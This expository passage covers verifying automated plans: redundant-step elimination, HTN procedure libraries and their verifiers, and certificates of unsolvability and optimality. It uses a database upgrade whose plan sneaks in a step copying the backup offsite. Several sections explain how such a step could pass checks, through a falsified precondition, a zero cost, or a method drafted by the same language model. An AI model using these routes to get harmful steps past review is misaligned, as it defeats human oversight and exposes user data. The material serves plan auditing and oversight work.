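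Action Elimination is greedy. It accepts the first successful removal without comparing alternatives. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example, restated here with lamps, in which this leaves a longer plan than necessary. Lamps A, B and C are off, and the goal is to turn all three on. The plan has five steps: switch A and B on together, switch both off together, switch A on, switch C on, switch B on. Action Elimination drops the first step, then skips the second because the lamps are already off, and ends with the last three steps. None of those can be removed, so the result is perfectly justified, even though the first and fourth steps of the original plan would have been enough.

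A *minimal reduction* is the lowest-cost plan that can be made by only deleting steps from the original. A plan with steps that weren't in the original may have an even lower cost, and ruling that out requires a proof of minimum cost.

*Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2023) turns the search for a minimal reduction into a planning problem. For each step of the original plan, the new problem has two actions, one that applies the step and one that skips it. A counter keeps the steps in their original order. Applying a step has its original cost and skipping it costs zero, so a planner that guarantees the lowest total cost finds the best set of steps to keep. For the five-step plan there are ten actions, and the planner would skip copy-out and apply the rest. Steps that originally cost zero need a small positive cost in the new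 problem, because otherwise skipping them would not lower the total.

The search is often short because many steps clearly have to stay. In the four-step plan, only upgrade produces new-version, so no reduction can omit it. Upgrade needs stopped and backed-up, which only stop and back-up produce, so these two must stay as well. Start must also stay because, although running is true in the initial state, stop removes it and only start restores it. This proves that the plan is perfectly justified without testing any of its 15 groups.

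Salerno and colleagues tested the method in 2025 on 700 plans for competition problems, produced by five planners run to find any plan as quickly as possible. Within limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory, the method found a minimal reduction for 688 plans. An earlier exact method, which turns the question into a logical formula for a MaxSAT solver, found one for 687 but was slower on most of them. On average, inferences like those above settled over 85% of the steps in a plan. The worst case therefore seems uncommon in plans of this kind, although the method failed on 9 of the 47 plans in one domain. Some of the plans tested had thousands of steps.

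The average share of redundant steps varied by planner, from about 4% in plans from LAMA and BFWS to 12% in plans from Madagascar and 23% in plans from YAHSP3. A fast planner may have left an unnecessary step in the plan, so such a step is weak evidence of bad intent.

Copy-out is a rarer type of step, however, because no later step or goal uses any of its effects. Only 0.7% of the steps in the 700 plans were of this type or served only steps of this type. When Salerno and colleagues deleted half of each problem's goals but kept the plans, the share rose to 23.5%. With a quarter of the goals left, it was 41.1%. An unused step can therefore be a sign that a goal is missing from the problem file, so it is worth asking about the step before deleting it.

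When an approved plan has to change, a reviewer may still prefer deleting steps to accepting a new plan. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) consider an approved plan that no longer fits its budget. They note that space operators may prefer skipping some tasks to uploading a new, unverified sequence. Their method gives each goal a value and deletes steps to fit the budget, keeping as much total value as possible and leaving the remaining steps in order. Deciding whether a plan can retain a given value within the budget is again NP-complete.

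### Precautions and checks

These methods check only whether the plan needs a step to reach the stated goal. An administrator might add a step that copies the backup to a second disk in the same building. If that step produces only the fact spare-copy, which nothing uses, it looks the same as copy-out in the table of links, and Action Elimination would delete both. It is safer to have the procedure list such steps for a reviewer to question than to let it edit the plan.

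If the precaution is worth having, the author can add spare-copy to the goal or make it a precondition of upgrade. The goal or upgrade then depends on the step, so later reviewers can see why it is there. But the same kind of edit would also justify copy-out, so someone other than the author should approve the edit.

Steps that only gather information have a similar problem. A test that the backup file opens correctly changes nothing in the database, so an action model may give it no effects. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, allows for such steps by defining an action as redundant only if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and meets no precondition of a later step. In a classical model, the author can get much the same result by giving the test an effect, backup-tested, and making upgrade require it.

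A language model might recognise the purpose of a precaution without such an edit. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) uses one model to judge another's plan, explain each action and mark those that should be removed. The explanations can draw on knowledge that is not in the action model, but they are not guaranteed to be right. A validator can determine whether a plan works without a certain step. *ACPBench* (2024) uses this to test language models, asking whether a plan still works after one action or two consecutive actions are removed. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests recent open models on eight kinds of planning question, including 130 questions about justification from a harder version of ACPBench.

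### Justified steps that do harm

The opposite error is more serious. If someone adds copied-out to the preconditions of upgrade, copy-out gains a link to upgrade, the four-step plan becomes invalid, and the five-step plan becomes perfectly justified. The outside copy then passes every test in this section.

A reviewer can't detect this from the plan, because the false statement is in the action model. The reviewer can follow the link to the new precondition and ask for its source, such as the manual for the database software. An administrator can also run the upgrade on a test database without sending a copy out. If it succeeds, the precondition is false. The constraint `(always (not (copied-out)))` also helps, because no plan can satisfy it under the altered action model. Someone then has to choose openly between the rule and the precondition.

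Even when a plan needs the precondition that an action supplies, a less harmful action may be able to supply it. Suppose upgrade requires a second copy of the backup, and both copy-out and a local copying action can make one. A plan that uses copy-out is still perfectly justified, because deleting copy-out breaks the plan and the deletion test doesn't try the local action as a replacement. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a test that can find such replacements. When a user asks why an action is in the plan, the system removes that action from the action model and plans again. Here the planner would find the local copying action, and the reviewer could ask why the original plan had sent the data outside.

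A necessary step can also have an unwanted side effect. Suppose back-up leaves its file in a folder that anyone on the company network can read, and the action model records this as the fact exposed. Back-up is still justified because upgrade requires the fact backed-up. To find the problem, a reviewer needs a list of every step's unused effects, including those of justified steps. The list would include exposed because nothing else in the plan uses it.

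The list should also cover deletions. If upgrade removed a fact called access-log-kept, no causal link would include it, because no step in the plan needs the log. A hard constraint can then forbid the effect, and the author must find another way to make the backup or preserve the log.

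## Can a library of approved procedures limit what a planner may do?

A hierarchical task network (HTN) limits a planner to procedures that its designer has written down and permitted. A plan that doesn't follow them is not a solution, even if every step works and the goal holds at the end. A hard constraint, by contrast, excludes copy-out from a plan only if someone thought to forbid it.

### From a task to a plan

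An HTN planner starts from an initial *task network*, a set of tasks whose order may be only partly fixed. It then applies methods until only actions remain, and those actions must be able to run from the initial state.

Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, gave a short definition of HTN planning that later papers adopted. In this definition, a *decomposition* replaces a compound task with new tasks. Any task that had to come before or after the compound task must then come before or after all of the new ones.

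In HDDL, the extension of PDDL for hierarchical problems, an author could write this method for the compound task renew:

```
(:task renew :parameters ())

(:method upgrade-safely
  :parameters ()
  :task (renew)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (s1 (stop))
    (s2 (back-up))
    (s3 (upgrade))
    (s4 (start))))
```

The keyword `:ordered-subtasks` means that the steps happen in the order listed. For a partial order, the author would write `:subtasks` and add the required pairs, such as `(< s1 s2)`. The problem file keeps its initial state and goal, and also names the task to carry out:

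```
(:htn
  :parameters ()
  :ordered-subtasks (and (t1 (renew))))
```

Since renew has only one method, the planner has no choice to make, and the four-step plan is the only solution. The table compares it with three other plans from earlier sections:

| Plan | Every step applies | Goal holds at the end | A decomposition produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop, back-up, upgrade, start | yes | yes | yes |
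| stop, back-up, copy-out, upgrade, start | yes | yes | no |
| stop, back-up, start, stop, upgrade, start | yes | yes | no |
| stop, upgrade, start | no | – | no |

In PDDL without constraints, only the middle two columns matter. The upgrade then has infinitely many valid plans, because a plan can stop and start the database any number of times. An HTN verifier also has to check the last column. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017) point out in *This Is a Solution! (... but Is It though?)* that the two checks are independent. A validator such as VAL can check that the steps work, and a separate program can look for the decomposition.

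### Reviewing the library once

A reviewer can study a library of methods in advance and have a program check that each new plan follows them. The library also excludes harms that nobody has named. For example, the action that emails the backup doesn't list copied-out among its effects, so the constraint against outside copies doesn't catch it. A plan with that action still fails the HTN check, because no method contains it.

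Methods also keep precautions in a plan. Action Elimination would delete a step that makes a spare copy of the backup, but if the method includes that step, a plan without it is not a solution. Anyone who shortens an HTN plan after planning should therefore check it against the library again. The step is there because the procedure requires it, and a reviewer who wants a further reason has to ask whoever approved the procedure.

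The library can't prevent harm from an approved step if the step's action model omits the harmful effect. Approving every method also doesn't amount to approving every plan, because methods combine. Suppose the author replaces back-up in the method with a new compound task, secure, and writes two methods for it. The first is back-up alone. The second, intended for a database of public maps, is back-up followed by copy-out. Both are reasonable, but the planner may now use the second for the customer database, and the five-step plan becomes a solution. The author can prevent this by giving the second method a precondition, such as `(public-data)`.

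The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of compound tasks. If a procedure contains ten compound tasks with three methods each, the library has thirty methods for them but permits up to 59,049 different plans.

Partial order adds further combinations, because the steps of unordered tasks can interleave. Suppose administrators also want a trial run of the database, and they write a compound task try-out whose method is start, then stop. They put renew and try-out in the initial network without ordering them. There are fifteen ways to merge the two procedures, and three of them can run:

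- stop, **start, stop**, back-up, upgrade, start
- stop, back-up, **start, stop**, upgrade, start
- stop, back-up, upgrade, **start, stop**, start

The administrators probably intended the last plan, which tries out the new version before putting it into service. The middle plan is the earlier one with the outdated backup. Neither method is at fault, and a reviewer who read them separately would have approved both. The administrators can fix the problem by putting the trial run inside the method for renew, between upgrade and the final start.

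### Good plans that the library refuses

Suppose the problem file already lists last night's backup. The plan stop, upgrade, start would then work, but no method produces it, so the planner has to make a second backup. Geier and Bercher quote Kambhampati and colleagues (1998), who consider this a general weakness of HTN planning: an agent becomes less able to respond to situations that nobody anticipated when writing the methods. For a reviewer, this restriction is partly the purpose of the library, but someone has to keep adding methods for new situations as they come up.

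The author could add a second method for renew with the steps stop, upgrade and start, and the precondition `(backed-up)`. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2021) explains that HDDL treats such a precondition as an extra action with no effects, placed before all the method's other steps. If the whole problem is totally ordered, this determines exactly when the condition must hold. Otherwise, steps from other tasks can come between the condition and the method's first real step.

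For example, a method for `renew` might require that no clients are connected. If the network also contains an unordered task that opens the database to clients, a plan can satisfy the condition, let clients in and then stop the database while they are using it. A condition that must hold when the database stops should therefore be a precondition of `stop`.

### Methods written by a language model

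Agents that use tools can also have libraries of this kind, such as the library of sub-plans in *Soteria*. Writing methods by hand takes time, but a language model can draft one in seconds. If the planner may use a drafted method immediately, the library no longer restricts the model. The model can write a method that includes copy-out, and the five-step plan that sends the backup out will pass the check. The check will be correct, but it will only show that the plan follows a procedure the same model wrote.

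An organisation can keep the restriction by treating a drafted method as a request to change the library. The verifier keeps using the last approved version and records that version with each approval. A reviewer needs to know which plans the new method would permit, including plans that combine it with older methods. If no task in the library can lead back to itself, a program can list all the plans before and after the change and report the difference, although the list may be long. If the library has recursion, no program can always decide whether a new method permits any new plans, because the same question about context-free grammars is undecidable. Hard constraints such as `(always (not (copied-out)))` provide a second safeguard, since they apply whatever the methods contain.

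### Task insertion

Some hierarchical planners are allowed to add actions that no method contains. Geier and Bercher studied this setting, *HTN planning with task insertion*, because it addresses the objection about unforeseen situations. The planner still has to decompose the initial task, but it may then insert any actions from the action model wherever they fit.

Allowing insertion removes this restriction for the database. The planner can solve the problem by decomposing renew into the four approved steps and inserting copy-out after back-up. Inserting start and stop in the same place produces the plan with the outdated backup. The library still guarantees that all the approved steps occur in the approved order, but it no longer limits what other steps the plan contains. A statement that a plan "follows the approved procedure" could mean that it includes the approved steps in order or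 that it includes only those steps, so a reviewer should ask whether the planner and the verifier allow insertion.

An author can allow some flexibility without allowing general insertion. A compound task called optional-check could have one method that queries the database's status and another that contains no steps. The planner may then include or omit the query at a place the author chose.

### Checking a plan as a parser checks a sentence

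Methods resemble the rules of a grammar. A grammar rule might replace "sentence" with a subject followed by a verb, and a method replaces the task renew with stop, back-up, upgrade and start. Compound tasks correspond to grammatical categories, actions to words, and the plans a library permits correspond to the sentences of a language.

Höller, Behnke and colleagues made this comparison precise in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014). If every method is totally ordered, the sets of plans that HTN problems can describe are exactly the context-free languages, the class that covers the basic syntax of most programming languages. A program can then check a plan by parsing it, in time proportional to the cube of the plan's length.

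The method is fast because, under total order, the steps from any one task always form an unbroken stretch of the plan. A plan of n steps has n(n+1)/2 stretches, which is 10 for the four-step plan and 5,050 for a 100-step plan. The verifier starts with single steps and records which tasks could have produced each one. It then does the same for longer stretches by splitting each into shorter ones it has already examined. The plan follows the library if the initial task can produce all of it. No task can produce any stretch of the five-step plan that contains copy-out, so that plan fails the check.

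This approach fails when methods are partially ordered, because a task's steps can be scattered among the steps of other tasks. The verifier may have to consider any subset of the plan's steps, and a hundred steps have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Höller and colleagues showed that partially ordered methods can describe some sets of plans that no context-free grammar can. With task insertion, the sets are all regular languages, which are simpler and which a program can recognise with a fixed amount of memory. That amount can be enormous, so insertion doesn't make checking easy.

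### Why partial order makes checking hard

*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that checking a plan against partially ordered methods is NP-complete, even when the actions are given in a fixed order that is already known to be executable. The proof encodes vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, as a library of methods.

The puzzle can be stated as one about guards in a museum. Rooms A, B and C lie in a row, with one corridor from A to B and another from B to C, and the museum wants to know whether a single guard can stand at one end of every corridor. The corresponding HTN problem has one action for each room, and the plan to verify contains each action twice, once for every corridor:

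A, A, B, B, C, C

The initial network contains four unordered tasks:

- Each of the two corridors has a task, and its methods replace it with the action of the room at either end.
- Each of the two rooms without a guard has a task, and its methods replace it with two copies of any one room's action.

To produce the plan, the unguarded-room tasks must use up both copies of two actions, and the corridor tasks must use the remaining copies. If the unguarded rooms are A and C, both copies of B remain. Each corridor has B at one end, so the corridor tasks can use these copies. The decomposition therefore works, and a guard in B solves the puzzle. If the verifier instead tries A and B as the unguarded rooms, only copies of C remain, and the task for the corridor from A to B can't use them.

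If a corridor from A to C is added, the plan contains three copies of each action, and the three corridors have to share the copies from a single room. Each room is on only two corridors, so no decomposition exists, just as no single guard can cover all three corridors. For more than one guard, the construction also needs filler tasks but works the same way. A verifier that could quickly check such plans could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which nobody knows how to do.

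The proof uses actions with no preconditions or effects and methods with no recursion, so simplifying a library in those respects doesn't remove the worst case. The difficulty comes from many identical steps that could belong to different tasks. The database upgrade has hardly any repeated steps, so a verifier would have little to work out.

### Asking the planner for its decomposition

The verifier has less work if the planner also reports how it produced the plan. For the upgrade, it could number the steps and add one line for each method it used:

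```
0 stop
1 back-up
2 upgrade
3 start
4 renew -> upgrade-safely 0 1 2 3
```

A short program can check this record by confirming that upgrade-safely is a method for renew, that its subtasks match steps 0 to 3 in a permitted order, and that every step has exactly one parent. The five-step plan would fail this check because either copy-out would have no parent or the record would name a method that the library doesn't contain. Höller and colleagues report that the 2020 International Planning Competition required entrants to supply such records so that the organisers could check plans in polynomial time.

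Behnke and colleagues proved that a list of the methods used isn't enough in general. If the plan is partially ordered and contains the same action several times, the verifier still has to work out which copy came from which method, and that problem is again NP-complete.

The record is also useful to people, because it groups the steps under the procedures they came from. A reviewer of a plan with three hundred steps could start with the dozen procedures at the top. But a record isn't always available. Many planners rewrite the methods before searching and would have to undo those changes to report the original ones. A plan that someone edited afterwards may no longer match its record, and a sequence of commands observed on a server never had one. In these cases, a verifier has to find a decomposition itself.

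### Programs that find the decomposition

Behnke, Höller and Biundo presented their 2017 program as the first HTN plan verifier. It writes a logical formula that can be true only if some tree of decompositions has the initial task at the top and the plan's actions at the bottom. A SAT solver then searches for a way to make the formula true. The formula needs a limit on the tree's height. If a plan has n steps and the library has c compound tasks, a height of 2n(c + 1) is always enough, because a taller tree would repeat work without adding steps. For the database this gives 16, although the actual tree has only one level below renew. Behnke and colleagues also found tighter limits, up to 1,000 times lower on their test problems. Without them, many formulas would have had over a billion clauses.

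The researchers tested the verifier on 101 problems with plans of up to about 35 steps. It confirmed every correct plan in less than 451 seconds. They also generated 505 random sequences of executable actions. The verifier rejected all but five, which the researchers checked by hand and found to be real solutions. Plans with a single wrong action were harder to reject and took up to 1,123 seconds.

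Höller and colleagues turned verification into a planning problem. Their program changes the original problem so that the given plan is the only one possible. It adds a marker for each position in the plan. The action at position 3, for example, requires marker 2 and replaces it with marker 3. Every action outside the plan gets a precondition that can never hold, and the goal requires the last marker. An ordinary HTN planner can solve the changed problem exactly when the original plan is valid. For the five-step plan, the planner would need copy-out to reach marker 3, but no method supplies it.

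They compared this approach with the 2017 verifier and a parsing program by Barták and colleagues, using plans from the 2020 competition's problems. The table gives the share of plans that each verifier handled within ten minutes and 8 GB of memory:

| Verifier | 10,963 totally ordered plans | 1,077 partially ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 SAT verifier | 8.3% | 72.0% |
| Parsing | 23.5% | – |
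| Compilation, with a search-based planner | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| Compilation, with a SAT-based planner | 89.2% | 98.9% |

The totally ordered plans were much longer, averaging 239 steps against 26, which probably explains why the 2017 verifier did worse on them even though they are easier to verify in theory. Only three plans in the collection were invalid, so the results show that the programs can confirm valid plans but provide almost no evidence about whether they catch invalid ones, which matters more in an audit.

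Lin, Behnke and Bercher (2023), in *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, tested both on partially ordered problems. To create more invalid plans, they took valid ones and added an action, deleted one or swapped two. The five-step plan, with its one added action, is a plan of this kind. They compared a new SAT verifier with the compilation approach:

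| Verifier | Valid plans confirmed (of 1,211) | Invalid plans rejected (of 339) |
|---|---|---|
| New SAT verifier, tight height limit | 1,206 | 339 |
| New SAT verifier, loose height limit | 1,206 | 317 |
| Compilation, with a search-based planner | 1,115 | 300 |
| Compilation, with a SAT-based planner | 1,201 | 64 |

The last row shows the risk of choosing a verifier by its success on valid plans. The 64 plans this verifier rejected all contained actions that didn't exist in the problem, so a simple look-up was enough to reject them. It failed on every invalid plan that needed more than a look-up. Lin and colleagues found that the height limit matters only for invalid plans, since the verifier has to reach the limit before it can conclude that no decomposition exists. An auditor should treat a time-out as a failure to verify, because the plans that time out may be the invalid ones.

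### Libraries with variables

Nearly all these verifiers first *ground* the model, replacing each variable with every possible object. In a company with fifty databases, an action with three database parameters becomes 125,000 separate actions. The best configuration of Höller and colleagues could not verify 67 totally ordered plans, and 43 of those failed during grounding, before the search for a decomposition began.

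Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, studied how hard it is to check a plan against the lifted model, which is the original model with its variables. They proved bounds but did not build a verifier. In general the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases require exponential time. If every method contains at least one task, it is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, although the check may still take very long. Both results hold even when tasks are totally ordered, a restriction that makes checking easy on a grounded model.

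Plans can be hard to check because the parameters of a compound task can store information. A method can replace a task with another that has slightly different parameters, much as a computer changes one cell of its memory. A plan with a single action can therefore result from an extremely long chain of decompositions, and with empty methods even a plan with no actions can be hard to check. Lauer and colleagues nevertheless expect that working on the lifted model can take less computation than working on the grounded one, which may be exponentially larger. Authors can make checking easier by avoiding empty methods. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones had no empty methods.

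### When no plan follows the library

A verifier always finishes in principle, because the given plan limits how tall the tree of decompositions has to be. A planner has no such limit because it starts without a plan. Geier and Bercher adapted a proof by Erol, Hendler and Nau to show that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a solution exists.

The proof places two context-free grammars side by side in the initial network, and their actions must take turns. An action from the first grammar writes a letter, and the next action, from the second, can run only if it has the same letter. A complete plan therefore exists only if both grammars can produce the same word, and no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of context-free grammars. The construction depends on both recursion and partial order. Whether a plan exists becomes decidable if an author avoids recursion, or completely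 orders the initial network and all the methods. Task insertion also makes it decidable, because the planner can insert the steps that a long recursion would have produced.

The database library is safe in this respect because renew leads only to actions. With a library that combines recursion and partial order, a systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Even when a search ends without a plan, the reviewer has little to check. Höller and colleagues note that a planner can support a claim that a plan exists by giving its decomposition steps. They knew of no comparable certificate in HTN planning for a claim that no plan exists, although researchers had developed such certificates for classical planning.

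## Can a planner prove that no plan, or no cheaper plan, exists?

A plan is evidence that a problem can be solved, because a validator can run through its steps. A claim that no plan exists, or that no plan costs less than 4, needs a separate proof because it covers every possible sequence of actions.

A reviewer could check by hand whether the database task has a plan. Its six facts have 64 combinations, so this would mean drawing 64 states, adding an arrow for every action and looking for a path to the goal. But each further fact doubles the number of states, and a task with 100 facts has more than 10³⁰.

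Most users therefore have to trust the planner's answer. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, point out that a bug, a hardware fault or malice could make that answer wrong. They also note that, to discourage guessing, the organisers of the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a task there as unsolvable.

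### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* outputs a certificate along with its answer, and a simpler, independent program checks the certificate. SAT solvers already do this. If a solver finds values that make its formula true, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If it reports that no such values exist, it outputs a proof. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that SAT competitions require these proofs from entrants and that formally verified checkers exist for them.

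The solver can then be as complicated as its programmers like. If a bug makes it produce an invalid proof, the checker will reject the proof, so the user gets no answer instead of a false one.

### A set of states with no way out

Suppose the backup disk has failed, and the administrator removes back-up from the action model. The upgrade now has no plan. To prove this, Eriksson and colleagues use an *inductive certificate*, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

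1. The set contains the initial state.
2. The set contains no goal state.
3. Every action that applies in a state of the set leads to a state in the set.

Anyone who starts inside such a set can never leave it, and the goal lies outside. For the database, a suitable set consists of all states with neither backed-up nor new-version. It contains the initial state, {running, old-version}. It contains no goal state, because the goal requires new-version. The third condition takes one check for each remaining action:

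| Action | Why it doesn't lead out of the set |
|---|---|
| stop | changes only running and stopped |
| start | changes only running and stopped |
| copy-out | needs backed-up, so it never applies in the set |
| upgrade | needs backed-up, so it never applies in the set |

The set has 16 states, but the database can reach only two of them. The other 14 include some in which the database is both running and stopped. Keeping these 14 in the set does no harm and lets the planner describe the set in a few words instead of listing its members.

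The set of all states without new-version also contains the initial state and no goal state, but it fails the third condition. It includes {stopped, backed-up, old-version}, where upgrade applies and leads out of the set. The database can't reach that state without back-up, but the checker can't use this fact unless the certificate includes it.

Every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, because the set of all reachable states always meets the three conditions. That set may be enormous, so a useful certificate describes a set by a formula, here "not backed-up and not new-version". To test an action, the checker writes a second formula relating the facts before the action to the facts afterwards, then checks whether the two formulas together imply that the new state also satisfies the certificate's formula. Upgrade passes because it requires backed-up, which the certificate's formula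 excludes, so it can't be applied in any state the certificate describes.

Such tests can be slow for arbitrary formulas. Even deciding whether a formula describes any state is NP-complete. Eriksson and colleagues therefore restrict certificates to kinds of formula that a program can test quickly, such as binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a graph. This makes the checking time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. They also modified a planner to produce certificates and wrote a separate checker. In their experiments, the extra work for the planner was tolerable, and checking took a lot of computation but was feasible.

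### Proofs with several parts

A single set has to contain the whole argument, which is a problem for planners that use several kinds of reasoning. Many planners search with a *heuristic*, an estimate of the cost of getting from a state to the goal. Some heuristics can also detect that the goal can't be reached from a state, and the planner then skips that state. A certificate has to justify skipping each of these states. The 2017 certificates could do this for several heuristics individually, but a planner that combined two of them sometimes couldn't produce a certificate, because each heuristic needed a different kind of formula.

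Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, replaced the single set with a proof in steps. The central notion is a *dead* state, one that no plan passes through. For the upgrade without back-up, let S be the set used above. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The empty set is dead.
2. S contains no goal states, so the set of goal states in S is dead.
3. Actions lead from S only to S, and the goal states in S are dead, so S is dead.
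4. The initial state is in S, so it is dead.
5. The initial state is dead, so the task is unsolvable.

The checker has to examine the task only to verify the three conditions of the inductive certificate: S contains no goal states, no action leads out of S, and the initial state is in S. The other statements follow from fixed rules, and the checker only confirms that each rule's requirements appear earlier in the proof.

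The proof system is useful in longer proofs, where it can combine results from different heuristics. Two heuristics can each show that a different set of states is dead, using different kinds of formula. Under a further rule, the union of dead sets is also dead. The system also permits backward reasoning. Without the back-up action, no action leads from a state without backed-up to a state with it, and the initial state lacks that fact. All states with backed-up are therefore unreachable and so dead, even those from which the goal would be easy to reach. When a proof is invalid, the checker can report the step that fails, which helps programmers find the bug in the planner.

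### No plan for less than 4

Once the disk works again, the four-step plan is valid and has a cost of 4. Calling it *optimal*, meaning that no plan has a lower cost, also means claiming that it is impossible to reach the goal at a cost of 3 or less.

Research on this claim began later. Dold and colleagues found only one earlier paper on certifying optimality, published in 2023 by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson. It lists five properties that such certificates should have:

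- *Soundness*: if the checker accepts the certificate, the plan is optimal.
- *Completeness*: every optimal plan has a certificate.
- *Efficient generation*: a planner can produce certificates with at most polynomial extra work.
- *Efficient verification*: checking takes polynomial time in the size of the task and the certificate.
- *Generality*: many different planning algorithms can produce the same kind of certificate.

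The 2023 paper offered two methods. The first turned the question into an unsolvable task, which could be exponentially larger than the original. The second extended the 2018 proof system but suited only some heuristics.

Dold and colleagues instead apply the idea of an inductive set to pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. Their *lower-bound certificate* describes a set of such pairs and proves three lemmas about it. For the database and a bound of 4, the set could contain every pair that obeys these rules:

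| If the state contains | the cost so far is at least |
|---|---|
| stopped | 1 |
| backed-up | 2 |
| new-version | 3 |
| running and new-version | 4 |

A fifth rule excludes states that contain both running and stopped. The three lemmas are then:

- The *initial state lemma*: the initial state with cost 0 is in the set. It contains only running and old-version, so it breaks none of the rules.
- The *inductivity lemma*: if a pair is in the set, so is every pair that one action produces from it. For example, upgrade needs backed-up, so the cost beforehand is at least 2 and the cost afterwards is at least 3, as the third rule requires. Upgrade also needs stopped, so by the fifth rule the database isn't running, and the fourth rule doesn't apply yet. If start then makes running true, the cost rises to at least 4.
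- The *goal lemma*: every goal state in the set has a cost of at least 4. The fourth rule states exactly this.

Together the lemmas prove that no plan costs less than 4. A plan that cost 3 would have to start in the set, stay in it and end in a goal state, but the set excludes goal states at that cost.

### Writing the proof as inequalities

The lemmas need a notation that handles both facts and costs. Dold and colleagues use *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, which are inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. If a fact's variable is 1 when the fact is true, the goal becomes

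running + new-version ≥ 2

Three more variables hold the cost in binary, as c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂. The proof can also introduce a variable that is 1 exactly when some inequality holds. With a variable called cost-at-least-2, for example, the second rule in the table becomes

(1 − backed-up) + cost-at-least-2 ≥ 1

If backed-up is 1, the first term is 0, so cost-at-least-2 has to be 1.

A proof derives new inequalities from old ones with a few rules of arithmetic, such as adding two inequalities or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. Dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 3 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1.5, and since x and y are whole numbers, x + y ≥ 2. A proof may also assume the opposite of a claim and follow the forced values until two of them conflict. One such step proves the goal lemma. If a pair in the set had a goal state and a cost below 4, running and new-version would both be 1, so the fourth rule would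 force the cost to be at least 4, which is a contradiction.

VeriPB, an existing checker also used for other optimisation problems, can check these proofs. The verifier built around VeriPB takes the original task, the certificate and the plan's cost, which an ordinary plan validator supplies. It also confirms that the inequalities describe the original task, since a planner could otherwise submit a valid proof about a different task.

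Dold and colleagues use A\*, the most common search algorithm for optimal planning, to show that planners can produce such certificates. A\* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first plan A\* returns is optimal. The certificate's set then consists of the states A\* has examined, with the costs at which it reached them, and the pairs that the heuristic rules out because the remaining cost would be too high.

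The heuristic must supply its own part of the proof. For example, a *pattern database* heuristic solves a simplified task that keeps only some of the facts. If it keeps only the facts `running`, `stopped` and `new-version`, the upgrade no longer needs a backup, and the cheapest plan for the simplified task costs 3. The real task can't cost less, because every real plan also solves the simplified one. The heuristic logs this reasoning as inequalities.

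Dold and colleagues calculate that logging the proof increases A\*'s work by at most a constant factor. Their analysis of the algorithm doesn't show how large that factor is in practice. They claim that their certificates have the first four of the five properties, but they call generality a conjecture because they worked out the details for only two kinds of heuristic.

### What the lower bound adds to a review

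The certificate shows that at least 1 of the five-step plan's 5 units of cost is avoidable. Deleting copy-out already showed this, but only by comparing the plan with a shortened version of itself. The lower bound covers every plan the action model permits, including those built from entirely different steps.

Optimality also depends on the costs in the action model. If the author gives copy-out a cost of 0, the five-step plan costs 4 and is optimal. A reviewer who relies on optimality to expose unnecessary steps should therefore look for actions that cost nothing. If copy-out costs 1 but someone has added copied-out to the preconditions of upgrade, the lowest possible cost rises to 5, and the planner can certify the five-step plan as optimal.

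### Proving the heuristic once for a whole domain

A certificate for each plan takes time to produce and check. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a heuristic correct once and reuses it for every task in a domain. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the heuristic and the proof that it never overestimates, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof.

The proof needs only two facts about the heuristic: its value is 0 in every goal state, and no action lowers the value by more than the action costs. In a domain where a lift carries passengers, the generated heuristic is

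2 × waiting passengers + riding passengers + other floors the lift must visit

Each waiting passenger still has to board and leave, and each riding passenger still has to leave. Each boarding or departure lowers the heuristic's value by 1, and each move reaches at most one of the floors. Since every action costs 1, the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost.

Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on 1,170 tasks from thirteen domains, with a limit of five minutes per task. It solved 348, and Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs, solved 272. LeanPlan's formally checked search code was slower, taking about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's when neither planner had a useful heuristic. Developing a heuristic and its proof took 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain on average.

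Each proof relies on assumptions about the tasks, such as every passenger being in one place. LeanPlan checks these assumptions first, and it rejected three of the 1,170 tasks for violating them. The same checks exposed a mistake in a published benchmark, whose initial state listed a tile as clear while a robot stood on it.

This approach gives a reviewer less to inspect than a certificate would. The proof concerns LeanPlan's own code, so it is useful only to someone who can run LeanPlan or who knows that it produced the plan. The proof also covers only optimality, so when LeanPlan finds no plan, that result does not prove that none exists.

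### Actions that take time

When actions have durations, a task can be impossible because there is too little time. In a standard example, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. A match burns for five seconds and a fuse takes two seconds to mend. The person has only one free hand, so they have to mend the fuses one at a time. One match is therefore enough for two fuses but not for three.

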